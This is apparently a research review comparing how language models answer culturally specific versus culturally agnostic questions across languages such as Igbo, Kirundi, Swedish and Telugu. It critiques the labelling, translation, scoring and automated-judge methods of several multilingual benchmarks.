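*TALES* (2025) found a similar gap between answering questions and writing freely about India. Models correctly answered an average of 77% of English-language questions about Indian culture, yet misrepresented the same kind of knowledge in stories. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a story set in Assam would therefore learn little from its quiz score.

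### English and Igbo prompts

Uzor and colleagues used three types of prompt. In Type 1, the instructions and the question are both in English. In Type 2, only the question is in Igbo. In Type 3, both are in Igbo. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy and the average total score out of 8 for open answers. The multiple-choice figures include results from prompts that told the model to answer as a particular kind of Igbo person, such as a married woman or a professor.

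| Model | Type 1, multiple choice | Type 1, open | Type 2, multiple choice | Type 2, open | Type 3, multiple choice | Type 3, open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 3.56 | 97.4% | 4.44 | 98.1% | 4.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 3.27 | 90.2% | 3.17 | 91.1% | 3.00 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 3.24 | 90.7% | 2.98 | 74.4% | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 3.20 | 91.6% | 3.12 | 46.1% | 2.80 |
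| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 2.98 | 60.0% | 0.68 | 51.5% | 0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B lost only 7 points when the multiple-choice question changed to Igbo, but another 46 when the instructions did too. Types 2 and 3 used the same questions, so a lack of cultural knowledge can't explain the second drop. The model may have had trouble with the Igbo instruction to reply with a single letter. Its score fell much less in the open format, where it could reply in sentences. A linguist later found minor problems in the wording of the Igbo instructions, which may have made them harder to follow.

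The multiple-choice format distorted GPT-OSS 20B's score even more clearly. The model left 60.5% of the questions blank because its internal reasoning used up the permitted length, and each blank counted as wrong. It was right on 97.0% of the questions it answered.

In the open answers, the change from Type 1 to Type 2 mainly affected the models' language. Linguistic Quality fell significantly for five of the eight models, whereas Epistemic Fidelity fell significantly only for Llama 3.1 8B. Uzor and colleagues infer that most of the models lacked the cultural knowledge in English too. But most scored so low on Epistemic Fidelity in English that their scores had little room to fall, so the study can't rule out that Igbo prompts also make it harder for models to use what they know.

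Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose cultural knowledge scores improved in Igbo. Its average Epistemic Fidelity score rose from 0.24 with Type 1 prompts to 0.58 with Type 2 and 0.78 with Type 3. Its multiple-choice accuracy was slightly lower in Igbo than in English, so multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown the improvement.

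## Do people agree on which questions depend on culture? Global MMLU and Nordic and Baltic tests

The label on CaLMQA's layoffs question was debatable. Two larger studies show how often such labels are in doubt, because they had several people label each question. Singh and colleagues used questions from MMLU, the English multiple-choice exam, and Thellmann and colleagues used questions from Nordic and Baltic tests.

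### Labels for 2,850 exam questions

About 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, all in English. They tagged any cultural, regional or dialect knowledge that a correct answer required, and a tag counted only if it got at least half of the votes. For example, a question about voting behaviour in the United States needs regional knowledge and one about a "Mom & Pop" business needs dialect knowledge, while a statistics question about ball bearings needs neither.

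Annotators voted to label 792 questions, or 28%, as culturally specific. Of these, 54.7% needed only regional knowledge and 32.7% needed only cultural knowledge. The label therefore has more to do with places and their institutions than with customs or beliefs. It also varied widely by subject, applying to 68% of humanities questions but about 3% of those in science and mathematics.

Of the culturally specific questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Nearly three quarters of the Western ones required knowledge of the United States. North America and Europe together made up 84.9% of the regional tags.

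Singh and colleagues then applied the English labels to versions of the questions in 41 other languages. A culturally specific question in the Yoruba version therefore usually tests knowledge of America, whereas one in CaLMQA's Kirundi set is about Burundi. A model could do well on one set of questions and badly on the other.

### Close votes

Singh and colleagues report high agreement in most subjects. Agreement was lowest in Moral Scenarios, even though every question in it was ultimately labeled culturally specific. This may be partly because their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same.

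The votes look more divided in Global MMLU Lite, a smaller set with 200 culturally specific and 200 culturally agnostic questions per language. Between three and eight people voted on each question, and they were unanimous on only 144 of the 400. Thellmann and colleagues checked the published labels against the votes and found that a question counts as agnostic only if more than half of its annotators said it needed no special knowledge, and otherwise counts as specific.

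This rule is broader than the one in the Global MMLU paper. Suppose two of four annotators say that a question needs no special knowledge, one says it needs cultural knowledge, and one says it needs regional knowledge. Neither the cultural nor the regional tag has half the votes, so the question is agnostic under the paper's rule, but its published label is "specific".

Such cases are common in Lite. Thellmann and colleagues give counts for 191 of its 200 specific questions. These counts imply that "no special knowledge" was the most common answer for 26 questions and tied for most common on another 62. One kind of knowledge was the most common answer for only 103. Lite probably has a larger share of doubtful questions than the full set, because Singh and colleagues left out the 14 subjects whose questions were all of one kind. But the broad rule does keep doubtful questions out of the agnostic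 group.

### Rankings on the two kinds of question

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on all 2,850 questions and then on each kind separately. Compared with the full ranking, the models moved an average of 3.7 places on agnostic questions and 7.3 places on specific ones. These figures are totals for all 14 models in one language, not shifts per model. Two neighbours trading places counts as two, so 7.3 places is equivalent to fewer than four such swaps, or about half a place per model. (The totals printed for the 42 languages actually average 8.0 for specific questions, while the agnostic figure matches.)

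Singh and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on which kind of question a test uses. However, the ranking on culturally specific questions would probably have differed more from the overall ranking even if someone had labelled the questions at random, because there are far fewer specific questions than agnostic ones. For example, if a model scores 66% on the specific questions and 60% on the agnostic ones, it scores 61.7% overall, which is 4.3 points from its specific score but only 1.7 points from its agnostic score. The ratio between these gaps is about 2.6 for any model, since there are 2.6 times as many agnostic questions. Scores on the smaller group also vary more by chance.

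The larger shift on culturally specific questions disappears when there are equal numbers of each kind. Singh and colleagues also ranked seven models on Global MMLU Lite in 15 languages. The rank changes they list add up to 56 places for the agnostic questions and 40 for the specific ones. Thellmann and colleagues compared 29 models on equal numbers of both kinds from MMLU, in English and five translations. Kendall's tau between the rankings on the two kinds was 0.91 to 0.94, so about 95% or more of the model pairs came in the same order. Many pairs were easy to order because the models ranged from under one billion to 123 billion parameters, but there is little sign that American cultural knowledge changes model rankings in general.

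The mix of subjects even determines which kind of question looks harder. On the full set, the models were *more* accurate on specific questions:

| Size of model | Agnostic | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Medium | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Large | 61.6% | 66.8% |

Science and mathematics, where the models were weaker, make up 45% of the agnostic questions but only 2.9% of the specific ones. Lite is the better comparison because Singh and colleagues mostly drew equal numbers of both kinds from each subject. In Lite, accuracy was lower on the specific questions, which agrees with the direction of CaLMQA's ratings. A set of agnostic questions that isn't matched by subject can easily create a gap or hide one.

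### Three annotators in each of five languages

Thellmann and colleagues used questions that people had written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian (Bokmål) and Swedish. They hired three professional native-speaking annotators per language through ProZ.com, a website for translators. Each annotator labelled 100 questions, for a total of 1,500 judgements of 500 questions.

| Language | Source of questions | Specific, by majority | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
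| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish | citizenship and residence tests | 97 | 84% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Estonian | school and other local exams | 22 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Lithuanian | local exams | 66 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | a public broadcaster's quizzes | 75 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Swedish | academic and professional exams, facts about Sweden | 59 | 83% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The Danish kappa is low because the tests about Denmark contained almost no agnostic questions. The published totals imply that only 18 of the 100 questions received any "agnostic" vote. All three annotators called two of these agnostic, two annotators called one more agnostic, and only one annotator called each of the other 15 agnostic.

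The Norwegian results are more worrying, because a quarter of the questions were agnostic and the annotators still disagreed on 35 of the 100. The type of material may explain the disagreement. A chemistry question in an Estonian school exam is easy to classify, but a broadcaster's quiz can include facts that Norwegians learn as general knowledge and foreigners might also know.

Annotators had more trouble deciding what *kind* of knowledge a question needed. With four options (cultural, regional, dialect or none), all three annotators agreed on only 269 of the 500 questions, and on 23 they gave three different answers. The Danish majority chose "regional" for 85 questions and "cultural" for six, while the Swedish majority chose "regional" for two and "cultural" for 52. The Danish and Swedish questions differ, but a question about a famous Swede or a Danish institution could reasonably get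 either label. Both studies avoid this problem by combining the categories into one "specific" label.

### GPT-5.2 as an annotator

Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to label thousands more questions. They refined its instructions on part of Global MMLU Lite and tested it on the other 217 questions, where it matched 73.3% of the published labels. It matched the annotators' majority label on 90.6% of the 500 Nordic and Baltic questions.

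On the English questions, it more often mistook specific questions for agnostic ones, recognising 61.7% of the specific questions and 84.5% of the agnostic ones. On the native questions, the opposite error was more common: it called 35 agnostic questions specific and 12 specific questions agnostic.

American assumptions are probably easy to miss in an English exam. With early versions of the instructions, GPT-5.2 overlooked clues such as miles, dollars and the vocabulary of Western philosophy, and it still missed many even after the researchers told it to look for them. The broad rule behind Lite's labels may also have made GPT-5.2 look worse, since the annotators' most common answer was "no special knowledge" for 13 of the 107 questions labeled culturally specific in this test.

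The two accuracy figures also seem to come from different outputs. GPT-5.2 assigned each question a kind of knowledge and, separately, a label of "specific" or "agnostic". The counts for the English questions match labels derived from the kind of knowledge, whereas the 90.6% uses the separate label. For that label, GPT-5.2 had to choose "specific" unless a question was clearly free of local references, which probably led it to label more agnostic questions "specific". Labels derived from the kind of knowledge match 92.8% of the native majority labels, so the gap between the two sets of questions is slightly larger when both figures use derived labels.

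High accuracy can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 labelled 92% of the Danish questions correctly, but labelling every question culturally specific would have scored 97%. The model mislabelled all three agnostic questions and five specific ones.

### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Suppose native speakers rate answers to agnostic questions higher than answers to specific ones. If some questions are in the wrong group, each group's average moves towards the other's. When the mislabelled questions are otherwise typical of the group they belong in, the effect is:

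measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

Here p is the share of the "specific" group that really is specific, and q is the share of the "agnostic" group that really is agnostic. With perfect labels, both equal 1 and the gap is unchanged, while random labels make the measured gap zero on average.

Treating the human labels as correct, the formula gives these results for GPT-5.2:

| Questions | p | q | A true gap of 10 points would appear as |
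| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordic and Baltic | 0.90 | 0.92 | 8.2 points |
| Global MMLU Lite | 0.80 | 0.69 | 4.9 points |

A study that relied on GPT-5.2 to sort English exam questions could therefore lose half of the gap before anyone rated an answer.

Human labels have the same problem, although nobody knows which annotator is right. When two annotators use each label at the same rate as each other, p + q − 1 for one measured against the other equals Fleiss' kappa. If the questions one Norwegian annotator calls agnostic and those she calls specific differ by 10 points, the expected gap using a second annotator's labels for the same questions would be 4.4 points. The corresponding gap would be 8.3 points in Estonian and 2.5 in Danish. Kappa is more informative here than the high Danish AC1 of 0.88, because measuring a gap requires agnostic questions as well as specific ones. Taking the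 majority of three votes, as Thellmann and colleagues did, should give more reliable labels than relying on one person.

CaLMQA picked its agnostic questions by hand, so q is probably close to 1. If one in ten of its specific questions were really agnostic, as the layoffs question arguably is, the measured gap would be a tenth too small. That error is minor compared with the effect of choosing easy agnostic questions.

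Labelling errors can also *widen* a gap if they are related to difficulty. A human or machine annotator might label a question specific because the subject is unfamiliar. Obscure agnostic questions would then end up in the specific group, and chatbots would probably answer many of them badly. Recalculating the gap with only unanimously labelled questions would be a useful check if enough agnostic questions remain.

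### Translated exams and native tests

Translated exams also contain very little about the places where people speak the language, and better labels can't fix that. Thellmann and colleagues made seven comparisons, all with the same 29 models, to test how well a model's score on translated MMLU predicts its score on tests written in the same language.

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so similar rankings prove little. The researchers therefore first predicted each native score from the model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. Then they added the translated MMLU score and measured how much the prediction improved:

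baseline: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score

extended: native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The improvement is the increase in R², the share of the variation between models that the formula explains. A test with a high baseline R² leaves little room for improvement, so the last column shows the increase divided by the share that the baseline left unexplained. GPT-5.2 produced the labels used for the second column.

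| Native test | Specific questions | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Baseline R² | Increase in R² | Increase as a share of what was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% |
| Lithuanian local exams | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% |
| Norwegian quizzes | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 52% |
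| Estonian local exams | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% |

The two Swedish tests show the clearest contrast. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, 125 from a mathematics and physics test, and only 80 from the university entrance exam. MMLU also covers medicine, mathematics and physics, which are much the same in Sweden as in America. SwedishFacts asks about Swedish people and events, which MMLU hardly covers, and the translated score added no statistically significant information about it (p = 0.24).

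SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven tests without answer options, as Thellmann and colleagues point out, so its format could explain some of the difference. This is a serious possibility, because models in the Igbo study with similar multiple-choice scores gave open answers of very different quality. The Danish tests are some evidence that content matters too, because they are multiple choice and almost entirely about Denmark, yet translated MMLU explained only 18% of the remaining variation. Running the same models on a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help separate the two explanations.

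By itself, the share of culturally specific questions in a test is a poor guide to how well translated MMLU predicts scores on it. Translated MMLU predicted scores on the Norwegian quizzes well, although 86% of their questions are culturally specific. It was less accurate for the Estonian local exams, where only 17% are. The Estonian result may be less reliable, because that test has only 224 questions.

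Using only the culturally specific questions from translated MMLU doesn't solve the problem either. When Thellmann and colleagues compared these questions with those in SwedishFacts, tau was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 for all questions. Apparently you can't infer much about a model's knowledge of Sweden from its knowledge of American law and politics, even when the questions about America are in Swedish.

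Translation can also affect scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally specific questions in three languages. In French, the models generally did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations, perhaps because much of the Yoruba text they learned from was machine-translated. A machine-translated exam could therefore overstate how good a native speaker would find a model's Yoruba.

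## Asking about one culture in two languages

A low score on questions about Burundi in Kirundi may come from poor knowledge of Burundi, poor Kirundi, or both. Researchers can begin to separate the two by asking the same questions in English too, and by asking culturally agnostic questions in both languages. This gives four scores. Here are invented ones for a single chatbot:

| Questions | Asked in English | Asked in Kirundi | Difference |
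| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culturally agnostic | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Culturally specific | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The top row shows that this chatbot scores 20 points lower in Kirundi than in English when local knowledge is irrelevant. With the same drop on the specific questions, it would score 30% on them in Kirundi. It scores 45%, and economists call the 15-point gap a difference in differences. Kirundi therefore seems to give the chatbot better access to its information about Burundi. The bottom row alone would favor asking about Burundi in English, because the chatbot's general weakness in Kirundi hides this advantage.

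### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, applied this design to 79 models in English and 13 other languages. Their culturally agnostic questions are the 2,058 that the Global MMLU annotators labelled agnostic. Their 6,093 culturally specific questions come from local exams and similar tests, including 73 in Japanese and 1,000 in Hindi. All the questions are multiple choice. The prompt for a culturally specific question names the country in both languages, so a model asked in English does not have to guess which country is meant.

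A difference of five percentage points doesn't mean the same thing at 50% as at 95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The log-odds of a correct answer are then simply ability minus difficulty. Each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language, but each question has only one difficulty, whatever the language. The method rests on four stated assumptions:

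- translation doesn't change how hard a question is;
- one number is enough to describe a model's ability on one type of question in one language;
- given that ability, getting one question right doesn't affect the chance of getting another right;
- higher ability always means a better chance on every question.

When the same question appears in two languages, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The estimate of interest is:

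local-language advantage = (local ability − English ability on specific questions) − (local ability − English ability on agnostic questions)

If the questions within each group are equally difficult, the invented scores give log-odds differences of −0.20 and −0.98, so the advantage is 0.78.

The item response model adds little to plain accuracy. Within each set of questions, its ability estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with accuracy. It also can't be used to determine whether specific questions are harder than agnostic ones. No question belongs to both groups, so raising the difficulty of every specific question by one unit, and every language model's ability on them by one unit, would leave all the predictions unchanged. The study therefore can't show whether language models know less about local culture than about other things. This doesn't affect the local-language advantage,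 which only compares languages within each group.

### An advantage in almost every language

Models did worse in the local language than in English on culturally agnostic questions, by an average of 0.79 in log-odds. On culturally specific questions, the result varied by language and model. The local-language advantage was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. The table averages the results by how much digital material each language has, with level 1 the lowest.

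| Level | Languages | Local minus English, agnostic | Local minus English, specific | Local-language advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Averaged over the 13 languages, the difference on specific questions is only about −0.04, which makes the advantage about 0.75. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in the local language would fall to about 51% for an agnostic question but only to 69% for a specific one.

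For Chinese and French, models on average did better on culturally specific questions in the local language than in English, even without correction. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in most of the languages, because they lost the least from switching out of English. On specific questions in Chinese, Chinese-made models gained 1.07 over English, compared with 0.28 for the others.

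### Why the estimate may be too high

Claude Sonnet 4 translated the specific questions into English. Native speakers then rated each translation from 1 to 3 and marked whether the question required local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues dropped every question whose translation scored below 3. The share of translations that scored 1 ranged from zero in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. The hired annotators spent around two hours on each language's set. If they spent that long on a set of 1,000 questions, they had about seven seconds per question, which is hardly enough time to read it in two languages.

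Even with perfect checking, the direction of translation would still be a problem, because the agnostic questions were originally in English and the specific ones in the local languages. Any loss in translation therefore lowers the local-language score on agnostic questions and the English score on specific ones, and both errors increase the estimated advantage. Memorisation would have the same effect, because MMLU is widely available in English and models may have seen the local exams in their original languages.

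*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) gives an idea of how much translation can affect scores. Hupkes and Bogoychev collected 500 questions about local subjects in each of 31 languages and commissioned human translations into and out of English. Replacing these with machine translations lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 4.5 points. That is more than the 3.1 points GPT-4o gained when asked about local subjects in the local language instead of English.

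Guessing can also create an apparent advantage where none exists. In the next example, asking in the local language halves the odds that a model can answer without guessing, for both types of question. When it can't, it picks one of four options at random.

| Questions | Knows in English | Knows in local language | Score in English | Score in local language | Difference in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
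| Agnostic | 67% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% | −0.59 |
| Specific | 33% | 20% | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

The calculation would give a local-language advantage of 0.18, about a quarter of the published average, even though the true advantage is zero. Guessing shrinks the difference more on harder questions, and the Rasch model does not account for guessing.

The questions also differ in subject. Many of the agnostic questions are about science and mathematics, and doing a calculation in Telugu may be harder for a model than recalling a Telugu festival. A fairer comparison would use agnostic questions of similar difficulty on similar subjects, with half written in each language.

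Guessing can shrink a difference but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain why models did better in Chinese and French than in English on culturally specific questions. Translation losses and memorised exams might explain it. The direction of the result is plausible, but 0.75 is probably an overestimate.

### Studies that compare raw scores

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, crossed language with culture using BLEnD's short-answer questions. They call their design the Dual Evaluation Framework. It has no agnostic questions. Instead, it puts the same question about two countries, such as the age at which children start preschool. These are the overall scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model:

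| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | 83 | 82 |
| China | 70 | 76 |

Asking in Chinese raised scores by six points on questions about China and lowered them by one point on questions about the United States. Across eight models, scores were higher in the local language than in English by 8.8 points on Chinese culture and 15.7 on Indonesian culture, but about one point lower on Iranian culture. Ying and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Persian to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no training in the language.

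Questions about America are an imperfect substitute for culturally agnostic ones, because English may help a model recall facts about America just as Chinese helps with China. BLEnD also scores answers by string matching, and a Chinese dish with one usual name in Chinese may have several in English, so some of the gain from asking in the local language could come from spelling.

*MultiLoKo* also found a gain from asking about a local subject in the local language, which Hupkes and Bogoychev call the "mother tongue effect". The gain was about six points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, which both scored around 34% on the original questions.

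The facts a chatbot got right also differed between the two languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 46% of the questions that it got right in at least one language correctly in both. Combined with its average scores, this implies that it answered roughly 20% of all the questions correctly in both languages, 15% only in the local language and 9% only in English. A bilingual user could therefore get more correct answers by asking in both languages, if they could tell which answer to trust.

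*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, conflicts with these results. It used 1,064 natively written questions about local culture in 11 languages. Translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, which is surprising because an audit found direct evidence in English for fewer than 5% of the non-English questions.

The conflict is less serious than it looks, because a raw comparison combines the loss from using a weaker language with any benefit for local knowledge, and either can be larger. On BLEnD, GPT-4 did much better in English than in Amharic on questions about Ethiopia, but better in the local language than in English on questions about Northern Nigeria. *MSQA* has no culturally agnostic questions, so its results could hide a local-language advantage.

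### Evidence from neurons

Ying and colleagues also looked inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A neuron here is a unit in the model's network that becomes more or less active depending on the text. For each answer, the researchers took the five most active neurons in every layer. They then compared the English and local-language versions of each question:

share of specialised neurons = top neurons in the local-language version only / all top neurons in the local-language version

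When the model did better on the local culture in the local language, the share was generally higher for questions about that culture than for the same questions about America. Llama 3 showed this pattern in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean. In Sundanese, where matching the language to the culture didn't help, the share was lower for local questions. Spanish didn't fit the pattern, and Ying and colleagues suggest this is because it resembles English.

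This is a correlation, and the causation may run in the opposite direction from the one the researchers propose. If a model answers correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English, different neurons will probably be active because the answers differ. The researchers did switch off top neurons and found that performance fell, but they used this to choose how many neurons to count. A more direct test would be to switch off only the specialised Chinese neurons and check whether scores on China fell further than scores on America.

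### The same advice in six languages

The language of a question can bring in cultural assumptions even when the question isn't about a particular place. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice based on real chatbot conversations and gave them to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. One request is for ways a 13-year-old can earn money from home, and another is for a week of meals without meat.

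An automated judge consistently scored answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than answers in the other three languages. The researchers then translated all the answers into English and had a judge assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the original language. For example, a meal plan of dal and paneer would suggest India, while one of oatmeal and peanut butter would suggest an English-speaking country. Neither plan is wrong, and a Hindi speaker may well prefer the first.

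The judge had to choose one of six cultures, with no option for "none", so even a generic exercise routine was assigned a culture. Jain and Chopra describe translating the answers but don't mention translating the questions, which the judge also saw. A question left in Hindi would have been an obvious clue. The questions weren't entirely neutral either. One concerns a house costing "75lacks", a spelling of *lakh*, the South Asian word for 100,000, so an answer about Indian mortgages would be sensible in any language.

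Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions about 29 regions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages. Adding random text to the questions also lowered its accuracy, but which text the researchers added made no significant difference. However, accuracy would also differ between languages if the model were simply worse at Swahili. To show that language and culture are linked, researchers would need to find that asking in Swahili lowers accuracy less on questions about East Africa than on questions about Brazil.

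The language of a question can also affect which source a chatbot relies on. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia page in English and its counterpart in one of five other languages. They asked only about facts that were newer than each model's training and that the model couldn't give without the pages. When the English page lacked the fact, GPT-5.5 and the other large models found it in the other page about equally well whichever of the two languages the question was in. When the researchers altered the English page to contradict the other one, models tended to follow the page that matched the language of the question. A Korean speaker and an English speaker could therefore get conflicting answers from the same two pages.

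### What native speakers add

In most of these studies, people wrote or checked the questions and software scored the answers. The exception is the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, in which a native-speaking linguist rated answers to the same questions in both languages. The linguist scored cultural accuracy separately from language, so clumsy Igbo need not lower the score for knowledge. The agnostic questions in the two-by-two design also help separate knowledge from language.

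The ratings support a local-language advantage only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gained 0.10 to 0.58 points out of 2 in cultural accuracy (95% confidence interval) when the questions changed from English to Igbo. Most of the other models scored too close to zero for a small advantage to show.

The linguist also recorded how answers failed. With English prompts, 93% of the answers were mainly invented. With prompts entirely in Igbo, 33% were mainly breakdowns, such as nonsensical text. Both count as wrong on a multiple-choice test, although only invention is clearly a failure of cultural knowledge.

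Automatic scoring can create a false local-language advantage. In *MultiLoKo*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to gain 24 points from being asked in the local language, four times as much as any other model, because it didn't give short answers in English in a form that the scoring program could read. A person reading the answers would have seen this immediately. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left the model out of their analysis of knowledge transfer.

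A stronger study would have several native speakers rate free-text answers in all four cells of the design. Professional translators could first put all the answers into one language, so that the raters would judge only the content, without knowing which language the chatbot had used. Other raters would judge the language of the originals. This would show whether asking in Igbo gets better information about the Igbo from a model, or only makes the same information sound more authentic.

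### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still get many culturally specific questions wrong, but they are improving quickly. On *MSQA*, GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% correctly, GPT-5.4 50.1% and GPT-5.5 55.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 39.5% correctly, largely because it gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

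Chen and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose. They tried the questions on GPT-5 and two other models, and flagged any that the models usually answered correctly as candidates for revision or replacement. Chemistry questions chosen this way would also produce low scores. The results show that the best models of mid-2026 have large gaps in their cultural knowledge, but they don't show that these models do worse on culturally specific questions than on culturally agnostic ones of similar difficulty.

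*The Masked Advantage* is the only one of these studies to give 2026 models both types of question in both languages, but its two groups of questions differ too much in subject and origin to compare directly. Its results do suggest that, as models' performance drops less outside English, poor command of a widely used language explains fewer of their mistakes about the places where people speak it. The error counts in the 2025 version of CaLMQA are still more direct evidence of the gap between culturally specific and culturally agnostic questions than anything in these newer studies. None of the studies here tests whether native speakers would still rate a 2026 model's answers lower on culturally specific questions.

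## Automated judges checked against native speakers

Native speakers rarely judge the newest models, partly because paying them is expensive. Arora and colleagues paid CaLMQA's annotators $7.50 to judge three answers to each question, which took 20 to 40 minutes. At that rate, covering the 51,700 questions in the 2025 version would cost about $388,000 and take at least 17,000 hours, even with only one annotator per answer. GPT-4 Turbo answered the roughly 2,600 questions in the 2024 version for $80, or about three cents each. Having a model judge an answer should cost about as much as having it write one.

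A cheap judge is useful only if its scores can stand in for a native speaker's. Researchers would need to show three things:

- The judge agrees with native speakers about as well as they agree with one another.
- The test includes good and bad answers of the kind that the judge will later score. If nearly every answer is good, a judge can match people by giving everything the same mark.
- The judge is equally strict with both sides of a comparison. To compare culturally specific questions with agnostic ones, it must not be harsher or more lenient with either.

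### Six scales in CultureConverse

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated conversations about everyday problems in ten East and Southeast Asian countries. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father negotiates with a hotel about a tea ceremony for his child's wedding. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini plays the user and reveals the details gradually. The chatbot sees only the conversation and must work out which customs matter. GPT-5 mini then judges the conversation, using a list of relevant taboos and of points that good advice should cover.

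Each chatbot had 14,610 conversations, for a total of about 263,000. To check the judge, Tan and colleagues had 42 annotators score 1,250 conversations, 50 for each of 25 combinations of region and language. Three annotators scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six scales. Three scales rate the chatbot's advice for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (which includes respecting taboos). The other three rate realism: whether the conversation flows naturally, whether the situation is plausible, and whether the situation is typical of the user's community.

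The table gives the share of scores within one point of each other and the average distance between scores. The fifth column is an estimate explained below.

| Scale | Two people, within one point | Judge and people, within one point | Two people, distance | A fourth person, estimated distance | Judge, distance | Judge minus people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 90.0% | 89.2% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.33 |
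| Honesty | 89.7% | 94.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| Harmlessness | 90.6% | 90.5% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| Naturalness | 90.1% | 97.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Plausibility | 83.4% | 82.6% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Typicality | 81.1% | 86.1% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.29 |
| All | 87.5% | 90.1% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.13 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another, but the comparison favors the judge, as it did with PARIKSHA's combined verdicts. Tan and colleagues compared the judge with the average of three people, while they compared people only in pairs. If each person's score varies independently around the true value with standard deviation σ, the difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The difference between a fourth person's score and the average of the other three has a standard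 deviation of √(4/3) × σ, which is 18% smaller. The estimates in the fifth column are therefore the distances between pairs of people, reduced by 18%.

By that standard, the judge is about as good as one more annotator overall, but it falls short on helpfulness and harmlessness. It is also slightly below the human baseline for scores within one point on plausibility, its weakest scale at 82.6%. Harmlessness is the most worrying of the three because the judge was more lenient than people, even though it had a list of taboos to check. This weakens the reassurance Tan and colleagues take from the judge being slightly stricter than people on average.

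The near-perfect result for naturalness may mean little, because GPT-5 mini gave 92.7% of conversations a 4 for naturalness when it judged its own benchmark conversations. A judge that always gave a 4 would be within one point whenever the annotators' average was between 3 and 5. A correlation would show whether the judge can tell natural conversations from stilted ones, but Tan and colleagues report only distances and shares.

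The annotated conversations were also easier than the benchmark. The chatbot had received the hidden information about the user's culture and the taboos to avoid, so it probably made fewer cultural mistakes for the judge to miss.

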